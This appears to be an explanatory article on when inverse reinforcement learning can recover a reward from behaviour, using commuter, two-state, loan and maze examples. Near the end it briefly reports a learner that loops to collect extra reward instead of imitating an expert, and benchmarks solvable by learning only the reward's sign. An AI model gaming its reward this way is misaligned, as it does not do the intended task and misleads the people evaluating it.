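# When Behaviour Determines the Reward: Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

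## What does it mean to identify a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, from the behaviour of an agent that acts to maximise it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Identifiability is the question of whether perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine which reward produced it and, if not, how much would remain undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to determine utility functions from observations.

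### A decision problem with a bicycle

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities. For example, the state could be whether a commuter's bicycle is sound or worn each morning, and the actions could be riding it to work or leaving it at a repair shop and taking the bus.

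| State | Action | Reward | State next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | ride | 2 | sound with probability 0.8, worn with 0.2 |
| sound | repair | −1 | sound |
| worn | ride | 0 | worn |
| worn | repair | −1 | sound |

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 tomorrow counts as 1.8 today. The horizon is the number of decisions, here two mornings, though much of the theory lets it be infinite. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state and, when the horizon is finite, on each morning. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy. The trajectory "worn, repair, sound, ride" earns −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. The domain is the decision problem without its reward. It consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and distribution over starting states.

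Working backwards gives the best policy. The second morning is the last, so the commuter rides whatever the state of the bicycle. On the first morning, the commuter rides a sound bicycle but repairs a worn one, because riding a worn bicycle earns 0 today and 0 tomorrow, while repairing it earns 0.8 in total.

An observer who sees the mornings but not the reward column faces the inverse problem. One reason to solve it is imitation. In an example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), an engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a reward that makes a learning algorithm fly the same way. Another reason is interpretation. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) lists studies that model investors, farmers, doctors and animals in this way to understand what drives them. The third reason is to predict behaviour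 after a change, as when a bank wants to know how its customers will act in a different economic climate.

Ambiguity about the reward matters more for some of these uses than for others. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, point out that a heuristic choice among the candidate rewards is good enough for imitation, since the resulting policy performs at least as well as the expert's. It is not good enough for interpretation, because if very different rewards fit the same doctor's treatment decisions, picking one of them explains nothing about the doctor.

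### Infinite data and finite data

A reward is identifiable if infinite data would determine it, which is a separate question from how well a finite sample can estimate it. Cao and colleagues separate the two by splitting the inverse problem into stages. The first stage is to learn the policy, which can be done by counting. The fraction of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action, provided the agent keeps returning to the state. The second stage is to find which rewards could have produced the policy, given the exact policy and transition probabilities. More data help only with the first stage, because if two rewards lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both and, as Kang stresses, no estimator can tell them apart.

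A quantity can be identifiable and still be practically impossible to estimate from any sample that someone could collect. *What can be estimated?* (2019) gives simple examples from causal inference in which the estimators of identifiable quantities are unstable. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measures how estimation error changes with the data in a model of choice under risk and uncertainty. Doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the error in one identifiable parameter by 27 per cent, while adding the same number of risky choices instead brought no clear gain. Neither result follows from an argument that assumes infinite data. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) redefines identifiability for finite samples. Under its definition, identification succeeds if some estimator in a stated class reaches a chosen error tolerance, with a chosen confidence,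 at a given sample size.

Most theorems about identifying rewards assume infinite data, so collecting more observations cannot overcome a negative result. Positive results are less conclusive for a practitioner, who still has to find out how many observations are needed.

### The standard definition, and what a constant does to it

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if the map from θ to its distribution is injective, meaning that different parameter values always imply different distributions. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), statisticians broadly agree on this definition for parametric models. Identifiability fails when two structures imply the same distribution of the data, and econometricians call such structures observationally equivalent (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006).

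In inverse reinforcement learning the parameter is the reward and the distribution is over trajectories. Kim and colleagues note that the standard definition then fails at once under most objectives. Add a constant c to every entry in the reward column. Over a horizon of N decisions, the discounted sum of every trajectory rises by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}),$$

whatever the agent does. With c = 5 and two mornings, every trajectory gains 9.5, and the commuter has no reason to change anything. (This needs every trajectory to have the same length. An agent that could end the process early would care about the constant.) So two different rewards imply one distribution, and the model is unidentifiable for a reason that nobody should lose sleep over.

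*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats such cases as a matter of units. For an agent that maximises expected reward, multiplying all rewards by a positive number also does not change which behaviour is best, just as counting in cents instead of dollars would not. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states therefore represent the same incentives. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and advise ignoring it. They contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, where the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

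The remedy is to identify the reward's equivalence class, the set of rewards that count as the same, instead of the reward itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the task should require no more than this. In that setting, the unknown reward is added to a known reward for each task, which fixes its scale, and two rewards are equivalent across all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. "Identifiable" is therefore defined only relative to a choice of which differences between rewards count as harmless.

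### Why plain optimality leaves so much open

Constants and units would be a small nuisance if they were the whole trouble. Cao and colleagues credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with the early observation that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write R for the vector of rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy π, and P_a for the matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

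$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists each state's value, which is the discounted reward the agent expects to collect from there by following π. Multiplying by P_π or P_a averages that value over the next state. The inequality therefore requires that deviating once to action a never yields more expected discounted reward than following π.

A constant reward gives every state the same value, so the two averages in this condition agree and the left side is zero for any policy. This makes every policy optimal, so a constant reward always fits the data.

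Excluding constants still leaves many possible rewards, because the conditions are linear inequalities, which usually have a range of solutions. In the commuter example, suppose the repair has reward −k instead of −1. On the second morning, the commuter rides a worn bicycle as long as k is above 0. On the first morning, repairing it is better than riding it as long as k is below 1.8. Every value of k between 0 and 1.8 therefore produces the same policy, and even after infinitely many mornings an observer cannot tell a commuter who barely minds the repair shop from one who very nearly refuses to go. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics that favour the reward which most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. These heuristics select a single reward, but the behaviour gives no evidence that it is the true one.

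Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward only partially identifiable, meaning that the policy rules out many rewards but is consistent with several. Econometricians use "partial identification" or "set identification" in the same sense, for data that confine a parameter to a set without fixing its value. It still helps to check definitions when moving between the fields, because Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone.

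### The entropy bonus

Kim and colleagues complain that the constant-reward example has misled the field into thinking that rewards are never identifiable. The example depends on the objective. Under plain reward maximisation, every behaviour is optimal for a constant reward. If the objective instead had a single best policy for each reward, a constant reward would imply one particular policy.

The common model assumes that the agent maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy of its action choice at each step. The weight λ is positive. The entropy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent always takes the same action there and largest when all actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the method built on this objective the most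 popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

The solution has a compact form. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of being in s before choosing. In an infinite-horizon problem with reward r and transition probabilities P,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

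$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\!\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)} .$$

The softmax rule in the third line comes from an optimisation in each state. The agent picks probabilities m(a) to maximise Σ m(a)Q(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of m. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, makes log m(a) equal to Q(s,a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Substituting this solution into the objective gives the second line, a smoothed maximum. The resulting soft-optimal policy is unique and gives every action positive probability, and it approaches plain maximisation as λ shrinks towards zero. For a finite horizon, the same equations hold with a separate Q and V for each step, and V is zero after the last decision.

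In the commuter example, with λ = 1 and the original repair reward of −1, the commuter repairs a worn bicycle on the second morning with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 27 per cent. On the first morning, the values are 0.28 for riding a worn bicycle and 0.84 for repairing it, so the probability of a repair is about 64 per cent. If the repair cost 1.5 instead of 1, the second-morning probability would be about 18 per cent. Repair costs from 0 to 1.8, which all produced the same policy under plain optimality, now each produce a different one, so the frequency of repairs gives information about the cost.

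For the same reason, a constant reward can no longer explain every policy. If r(s,a) = c everywhere, every state has the same value, V = (c + λ log |A|)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. All actions then have equal Q, and the soft-optimal policy chooses uniformly at random. A commuter with a constant reward would repair with probability one half, so a repair rate of 64 per cent rules out a constant reward. Adding a constant to some other reward still doesn't change the policy, because it raises every Q in a state by the same amount and cancels in the softmax. But an observer who knows λ can now detect rescaling. For example, doubling every reward would lower the 27 per cent to 12.

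The model does not require that people enjoy randomness. Econometricians reach the same equations from dynamic discrete choice, in which the agent maximises without any bonus for randomness, but the appeal of each option is subject to a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models give identical distributions over the data when λ = 1 and the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero. Under either interpretation, the inference from a 27 per cent repair rate to a cost of 1 is only as good as the assumption that the agent follows this rule exactly.

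Even then, what the observer recovers directly is a comparison within a state. Taking logarithms in the softmax rule gives

$$\lambda\big(\log \pi(a\mid s)-\log \pi(b\mid s)\big) = Q(s,a)-Q(s,b),$$

and each Q mixes the reward now with the value of what follows. On the first morning the commuter's preference for repairing a worn bicycle over riding it comes to 0.56. That is −1 for the repair itself plus 1.56 for the better prospects tomorrow, but a reward of −0.2 and prospects worth 0.76 would give the same figure. The second morning breaks the tie, because no future is left to mix in, and the two mornings together fix all four rewards up to one shared constant. An infinite horizon has no last morning, and there Cao and colleagues find that the policy alone leaves one free number per state, the freedom known as potential shaping.

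## What must be specified before identifiability can be asked about?

The commuter's rewards are identifiable up to a constant over two mornings but not over infinitely many, although only the horizon differs. Identifiability therefore depends on a set of modelling assumptions, which an analyst has to state before the question has an answer.

### The MDP model

Kim and colleagues divide a decision problem into a domain, a reward, a horizon and a learning objective. The domain is again the problem without its reward. Their symbol T stands for the horizon minus one. The learning objective is the quantity the agent maximises, such as expected reward plus an entropy bonus.

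The observer knows all of these except the reward. About the reward, the observer knows only that it belongs to some family R, for example all functions of state and action. For each reward r in R, the agent's best policy gives every trajectory a probability. Write p_r for this distribution. The MDP model is the family

$$\{\,p_r : r \in R\,\}.$$

The model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ≅ if, for every pair of rewards in R,

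$$r \cong \hat r \iff p_r = p_{\hat r}.$$

Identifiability up to an equivalence relation requires that two rewards be equivalent exactly when they produce the same behaviour. Otherwise, the relation might group together rewards that an observer can tell apart. It might also separate rewards that produce the same behaviour, and then even infinite data would not reveal the class of the true reward.

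If ≅ is plain equality, we get the standard statistical definition, which fails because adding a constant to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Another choice for ≅ is what Shehab and colleagues call distribution equivalence, which holds whenever p_r and p_r̂ are equal. Every MDP model is identifiable up to distribution equivalence by definition. A theorem about identifiability is informative when its relation is defined without reference to behaviour, such as "the two rewards differ by one constant everywhere", and is then proved to coincide with distribution equivalence.

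The vocabulary varies between papers. Shehab and colleagues use "MDP model" for the domain, horizon and reward family, and treat the objective as fixed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) instead uses a behavioural model, a function from rewards to policies that has the transition probabilities built in.

### A two-state example

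Consider an example with two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The agent starts in L and makes two decisions, with no discounting. It earns 1 for staying in L, 2 for staying in R and 0 for moving from either state. The objective is expected reward plus entropy, with entropy weighted by λ = 1.

| First decision | Second decision | Total reward | Probability |
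|---|---|---|---|
| stay in L | stay in L | 2 | 0.40 |
| stay in L | move from L | 1 | 0.15 |
| move from L | stay in R | 2 | 0.40 |
| move from L | move from R | 0 | 0.05 |

The probabilities come from a formula that Kim and colleagues use for deterministic transitions. With r(τ) for the total reward of trajectory τ,

$$p_r(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all feasible trajectories. Here the numerators are 7.39, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and Z is 18.50.

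The formula follows from the softmax rule. At the first decision, the agent chooses an action with probability exp(r₁ + V₂ − V₁), where r₁ is the reward for that action, V₁ is the value of the starting state and V₂ is the value of the next state. At the second decision, the probability is exp(r₂ − V₂). Multiplying the two cancels V₂ and leaves exp(r₁ + r₂ − V₁), so Z is exp(V₁). The cancellation depends on the first action leading to one known state, because with random transitions the V₂ in the first expression would be an average over several states.

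The first two rows of the table sum to the probability of staying in L at the first decision, about 0.55. An agent still in L at the second decision stays again with probability 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. This probability is higher because an agent that moves at the second decision has no time left to collect the reward of 2 in R, as it could after moving at the first.

### Policies that change over time

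The agent behaves differently at the two decisions although it is in the same state, so its policy must depend on the decision number as well as the state. Kim and colleagues write a policy as a function of the state alone, which, read literally, excludes the policy behind the table. The best policy that treats both decisions alike stays in L with probability of about 0.62. Its expected reward plus entropy is 2.89, compared with 2.92 for the policy in the table. It also gives the two trajectories with total reward 2 different probabilities, 0.38 and 0.34, which contradicts the exponential formula. The formula is correct only if the policy class includes policies that change over time. Shehab and colleagues include such policies by defining a policy as a sequence with one rule for each decision.

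The choice of class also affects how much there is to observe. In this problem, a stationary policy, one that never changes over time, has two free probabilities, one for staying in L and one for staying in R. The time-varying policy has three. Up to an additive constant, the four rewards are fixed by three unknown differences, which the time-varying policy's three probabilities are enough to determine in this case. A stationary policy's two would not be enough.

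Over an infinite horizon, the problem ahead is the same at every step, so the soft-optimal policy is stationary and the model needs only stationary policies. With a finite horizon, a modeller could keep policies stationary by adding the time step to the state, so that "L at the first decision" and "L at the second" are separate states. But the family of all functions of state and action would then include rewards that change over time, which makes identification harder.

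### Why the objective needs a single best policy

The notation p_r makes sense only if each reward leads to one distribution. Kim and colleagues therefore allow only learning objectives that have a unique best policy for every domain, reward and horizon.

Expected reward alone does not determine a single p_r. In the two-state problem, the agent has two best plans, to stay twice or to move and then stay, and any random mixture of them is equally good. One agent with these rewards might always stay at the first decision, while another never does. The question of whether p_r equals p_r̂ therefore has no answer.

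One alternative is to compare whole sets of optimal policies. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this by defining rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every task. The comparison is well defined, but an observer of one agent sees only the policy it chose, not the full set of optimal policies.

An entropy bonus breaks the ties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact reason for a finite horizon without discounting. Let J(r, π) be the expected reward plus entropy of a policy π, J*(r) the highest value that any policy reaches, and p^π the trajectory distribution of π. Then

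$$J^*(r) - J(r,\pi) = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\pi}\,\|\,p_r\big).$$

The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. A policy that reaches the maximum must therefore generate exactly p_r. In the two-state example, the stationary policy's shortfall of about 0.03 is the divergence between its trajectory distribution and the one in the table. Their proof also covers continuous states and actions.

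An objective of reward plus entropy must also specify whether the discount factor applies to both terms or only to the reward. Kim and colleagues discount only the reward, while Shehab and colleagues discount both. If γ is 0.5 in the two-state problem and both terms are discounted, the agent stays in L at the second decision with probability 0.73, as before. If only the reward is discounted, the entropy bonus is relatively larger by then and the probability falls to 0.62. An observer who saw 0.62 and wrongly assumed that both terms were discounted would conclude that staying in L earns 0.5 more than moving, when the true difference is 1. The exponential formula with discounted rewards in the exponent holds only if the entropy is undiscounted.

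### Accessible states and starting states

Even with the entropy bonus, the best policy is not quite unique. The agent starts in L, so it is never in R at the first decision, and what the policy prescribes for R at that step does not affect the objective. Shehab and colleagues call a state accessible at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with positive probability. They compare policies only at accessible pairs of step and state, where the soft-optimal policy is unique. In the example, these pairs are L at the first decision and both L and R at the second.

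The observer loses no information through this restriction, because the trajectory distribution depends on the policy only at accessible pairs. The set of accessible pairs also doesn't depend on the unknown reward, because a soft-optimal agent gives every action positive probability and so reaches every accessible state.

Skalse and Abate handle unreachable states more simply in their infinite-horizon setting with stationary policies, by deleting them from the problem. That would not work for R in the example, because R is unreachable at the first decision but reachable at the second.

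Accessibility depends on where the agent starts, so the starting distribution can determine whether a reward is identifiable. Shehab and colleagues show this on a 25-cell grid with a horizon of 15. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays put. In an open grid, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant from any starting cell. They then add a barrier that lets the agent leave a strip of cells but never enter it. When the agent starts inside the strip, rewards there can change without changing the optimal policy. An agent that starts outside never visits the strip, so its behaviour carries no information about the rewards there.

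If the starting distribution gives positive probability to several states, the observer sees what the agent does from each of them. In the two-state problem, if the agent sometimes started in R, the observer would also learn its probability of staying in R at the first decision, in addition to the three probabilities already available.

### The horizon and the discount factor

With a horizon of one, the agent in the example would act only once, in L, where it would stay with probability 0.73. Both of R's rewards could then take any value without changing its behaviour. With a horizon of two, all four rewards affect its behaviour.

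The observer also has to know the horizon. Someone who saw the first decision of the two-decision problem and thought it was the only one would infer from the probability of 0.55 that the rewards for staying and moving differ by about 0.2. This is wrong because the probability also reflects future rewards, as on the commuter's first morning, and the true difference is 1.

Any reward received after the last decision must also be specified. Cao and colleagues allow a terminal reward that depends on the final state, and they require the observer to know it. Kim and colleagues set it to zero. If the agent in the example also earned 1 for finishing in R, then at the second decision staying in L and moving to R would each bring a total of 1. The agent's probability of staying would then fall from 0.73 to 0.50.

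An observer can learn the transition probabilities and the policy by counting, but not the discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon and for every discount factor below 1, any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, one agent's behaviour in one environment fits every such discount factor, and the analyst must get the value from elsewhere.

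### The reward family

The last thing to specify is the set of rewards that the observer considers possible. If a model is identifiable up to some relation for one set, it is also identifiable up to that relation for every subset, since there are fewer pairs of rewards to tell apart. But a subset can leave out the true reward.

The usual starting point is the family of all rewards that depend on state and action and stay fixed over time. Even this family cannot produce every policy. With three decisions in the two-state problem, the policy has five accessible probabilities, while the reward still has only three differences. Most time-varying policies are therefore not soft-optimal for any fixed reward. Shehab and colleagues test whether a policy is soft-optimal for some fixed reward by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution.

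Letting the reward change at each decision removes the limit on what the family can produce but makes the reward harder to identify. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) build on Cao and colleagues' result that every time-varying policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some time-varying reward, whatever value is assigned to each state at each step. In the two-decision example, such a reward has six numbers at accessible pairs, but behaviour gives only three probabilities, so three numbers remain undetermined instead of one. To choose among the candidate rewards, they look for the one that changes least often or one built from the fewest features.

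Requiring the reward to depend only on the state leaves a much smaller family. In the example, such a reward would make the agent choose at random at the second decision, because the action would affect neither the current reward nor any future reward. The observed 0.73 therefore rules out the whole family. If the true reward were state-only, the first decision would determine the difference between the rewards of L and R. Cao and colleagues derive the corresponding test for an infinite horizon, in which the observed policy must satisfy about one equation per state-action pair, with only one unknown per state.

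Many applications assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, on a grid where unrestricted rewards are not identifiable, and used the negative distances to the landmarks as features. For three of the four placements they describe, the behaviour determined the reward exactly, including any additive constant. This is possible when no combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, because adding a constant then produces a reward that is not a weighted sum of the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the changes in the weights that leave behaviour the same do not depend on the true weights, so an analyst can check a set of features before seeing any data.

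Kang separates restrictions on the family, which rule out some behaviour, from normalisations, which only pick one reward from each equivalence class. A standard normalisation in econometrics sets the reward of one action in each state to zero, such as replacing the engine in a well-known model of bus maintenance. Over an infinite horizon, this normalisation fixes the one free number per state and excludes no behaviour.

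Whether a condition is a normalisation depends on the other ingredients. The rewards in the two-state example satisfy this one, since moving earns zero from both states. But with two decisions only one constant is free, so setting two rewards to zero excludes some behaviour. Suppose staying and moving in R earned 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0. The probabilities at the second decision would stay the same, but the chance of staying in L at the first would fall from 0.55 to 0.31. No reward that gives zero for moving from both states produces this combination of probabilities.

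## What do proper, weakly identifiable and strongly identifiable mean?

A model is identifiable only up to some equivalence relation, so an analyst has to choose one. Kim and colleagues use two, one that compares the values reward functions assign to whole trajectories and one that compares the values they assign to single actions.

### Equivalence over trajectories and over state-action pairs

Write r(τ) for the discounted total reward of a trajectory τ over N decisions:

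$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

Two rewards r and r̂ are trajectory equivalent if, for each possible starting state s₀, there is a constant c(s₀) such that

$$\hat r(\tau) - r(\tau) = c(s_0)\quad\text{for every feasible trajectory } \tau \text{ from } s_0 .$$

They are state-action equivalent if a single constant c satisfies

$$\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) = c\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a .$$

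If two rewards are trajectory-equivalent, one trajectory is better than another from the same start by the same amount under both. If they are state-action-equivalent, the same is true of any two state-action pairs.

Two rewards can be trajectory equivalent without being state-action equivalent. In the earlier two-state example, the agent could stay where it was or move between L and R. Suppose instead that both actions take it to the other state. If it starts in L and makes two undiscounted decisions, it always acts once in L and once in R. Adding 1 to both rewards in L and subtracting 1 from both rewards in R then leaves every total unchanged, so the old and new rewards are trajectory equivalent but not state-action equivalent. If the agent could stay in L, they would not be trajectory equivalent either, because the change would add 2 to the total when it stays at the first decision and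 nothing when it moves to R.

An MDP model is weakly identifiable if it is identifiable up to trajectory equivalence, and strongly identifiable if it is identifiable up to state-action equivalence. With ~τ and ~sa for the two relations, and p_r again for the trajectory distribution under r, the definitions are

$$\text{weak:}\quad p_r = p_{\hat r} \iff r \sim_\tau \hat r, \qquad\qquad \text{strong:}\quad p_r = p_{\hat r} \iff r \sim_{sa} \hat r ,$$

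for all pairs of rewards in the family. In a weakly identifiable model, infinite data reveal how much more the agent values one trajectory than another from the same start. In a strongly identifiable model, they reveal this for single state-action pairs. Shehab and colleagues point out that nothing finer is possible when the family contains every function of state and action, because under the entropy objective a constant shift never alters behaviour.

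### Proper models

Each definition makes a demand on the data and a demand on the agent. The data must separate rewards that are not equivalent, and the agent must behave the same way under rewards that are. For trajectory equivalence, Kim and colleagues give the demand on the agent its own name. A model is proper if

$$r \sim_\tau \hat r \;\Longrightarrow\; p_r = p_{\hat r}.$$

Every weakly identifiable model is therefore proper by definition.

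Most objectives in reinforcement learning produce proper models, because they have the form

$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb E_\pi[r(\tau)] + f(\pi),$$

where f may depend on the policy and the domain but not on the reward. To see why this is enough, suppose that r and r̂ are trajectory equivalent, and let μ₀ be the distribution over starting states. Then, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(\tau)] = \mathbb E_\pi[r(\tau)] + \sum_{s_0}\mu_0(s_0)\,c(s_0).$$

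The last sum does not depend on π, since the agent does not control where it starts. Switching from r to r̂ therefore changes J by the same amount for every policy, so the same policy maximises both objectives. Because this maximiser is unique at every state the agent can reach, the two trajectory distributions are equal.

The entropy bonus is one choice of f, whether or not the agent discounts it, and a penalty for departing from some habitual policy would be another. The argument has two requirements, either of which a demonstrator can violate. The agent must add up rewards with the same discount factor that appears in the definition of trajectory equivalence, and it must value the total linearly, so that a constant can be taken outside the expectation.

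### A demonstrator with a different discount factor

Suppose an agent can take or decline a loan, and then acts once more. One reward function gives 0 for every action. Another gives 0.9 for borrowing, −1 for any action taken in debt, and 0 for everything else. If the discount factor is 0.9, borrowing and then acting in debt gives a total of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Every trajectory then has a discounted total of 0 under both reward functions, so the two are trajectory equivalent.

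Now suppose the agent actually discounts at 0.5. When every reward is zero, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 borrows half the time. When the loan is available, it is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to this agent, so the agent borrows with probability 0.60. The two rewards are trajectory-equivalent but produce different behaviour, so the model is not proper.

The loan is a case of potential shaping, which takes a function of the state and adds to the reward its discounted value at the next state minus its value at the current state. Here the function is 1 in debt and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate prove that behavioural models unaffected by potential shaping are not robust to a wrong discount factor. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), even a slight error in the factor can mislead the inference. Such errors are easy to make because demonstrators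 differ in how far ahead they plan. In a medical example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), weaning patients more aggressively corresponds to a smaller discount factor because it prioritises immediate changes in the patient's state.

The mismatch rules out weak identifiability in the loan problem, because the definition requires trajectory-equivalent rewards to produce the same behaviour. The problem can still be strongly identifiable, because over a fixed horizon a constant shift adds the same amount to every trajectory, whatever the discount factor, and so doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

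As an extreme case, suppose the analyst in the original stay-or-move problem assumes a discount factor of 0, while the agent weighs its two decisions equally. Only the first action, taken in L, then counts towards the trajectory total, so rewards that differ only in R are trajectory equivalent. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the rewards in R, and it determines all four rewards up to a constant. The model is therefore strongly identifiable but not weakly identifiable, contrary to what the names suggest. An analyst who knows the agent's true discount factor can fix the model by using it in the trajectory totals.

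### A demonstrator who stops at a threshold

An agent that gains nothing from total reward above 2 maximises the expected value of min(r(τ), 2) plus entropy. In the stay-or-move problem, the four trajectories have total rewards of 2, 1, 2 and 0. None exceeds 2, so the cap doesn't change their probabilities, which are 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05. Adding 1 to every reward raises the totals to 4, 3, 4 and 2. All four are now at least 2, so the agent chooses each trajectory with probability 0.25.

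This failure is more damaging than a wrong discount factor. The old and new rewards differ by one constant everywhere, so they are state-action equivalent as well as trajectory equivalent, and the model is neither weakly nor strongly identifiable. The data also cannot separate rewards that are not equivalent. Any reward under which all four totals are at least 2 produces the same uniform behaviour, however much its entries differ. The analyst would need to switch to an equivalence relation that compares capped totals, because changing the discount factor would not help.

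Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study a smoother version of this demonstrator. Their agent maximises the expected value of U(r(τ)), where U is a strictly increasing utility function representing its attitude to risk. In their example, a person chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 when they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble when they already have €1,000. Adding €1,000 to every trajectory could therefore change the choice. The policy also has to depend on the reward earned so far, not just on the current state.

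Lazzati and Metelli prove that U makes no difference if transitions are deterministic, because an increasing function doesn't change which trajectory is best. But their agent has no entropy bonus. A soft-optimal agent responds to how much better one trajectory is than another, and a curved or capped utility changes those differences even when transitions are deterministic.

### Why strong implies weak

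The agent with the wrong discount factor shows that a strongly identifiable model need not be weakly identifiable. But if a proper MDP model is strongly identifiable, it is also weakly identifiable (Proposition 1 of Kim and colleagues).

The proof must establish both directions of weak identifiability. If r and r̂ are trajectory equivalent, they produce the same behaviour because the model is proper.

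Conversely, suppose r and r̂ produce the same behaviour. Strong identifiability then implies that r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + c for every state-action pair, where c is a constant. Over N decisions, this adds the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹), to the return of every trajectory. The rewards are therefore trajectory equivalent.

The first half relies only on properness, and it is the half that fails when the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor. The second half relies on the fixed horizon, because the sum in brackets must have the same number of terms for every trajectory.

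### When episodes vary in length

When trajectories differ in length, adding a constant to every reward changes the total more for longer ones. In a maze where each step earns −1, without discounting, a three-step route to the exit earns −3 and a five-step route earns −5, so the agent does better on the shorter route. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 3 and 5, so the agent now does better on the longer route. The two rewards are state-action equivalent but produce different behaviour, so the model cannot be strongly identifiable.

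Proposition 1 can fail even if the agent cannot influence the episode's length. Suppose a coin toss after the first decision in the stay-or-move problem determines whether there is a second. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour, since the agent cannot prolong the episode to collect more of it. The behaviour still determines the four rewards up to a constant, so the model is strongly identifiable. It is also proper. But adding c to every reward raises the total by c for trajectories with one decision and by 2c for those with two. The shifted reward produces the same behaviour as the original but is not trajectory equivalent to it, so the model is not weakly identifiable.

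The problem has affected practical algorithms. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examine adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for fooling it. One common formula for this reward is never negative. In their example, an expert reaches a goal in two steps. The learner can do the same, or it can take the first step, go back, and then follow the expert's route. The formula gives 0.3 for the step towards the goal, 0.477 for the final step and almost nothing for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route totals 0.77 and the loop totals 1.06, so a learner that maximises this reward does not imitate the expert. Another common formula is never positive, and it can make a learner end the episode early in tasks where the goal is to survive.

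This also distorts tests of such algorithms. According to the documentation of the software library imitation, an algorithm can solve the standard test problems MountainCar and CartPole by learning only the sign of the reward. The episode ends on success in MountainCar and on failure in CartPole, so a constant reward of the right sign is enough to produce the desired behaviour. By default, the library does not allow several reward-learning algorithms to train on episodes of varying length.

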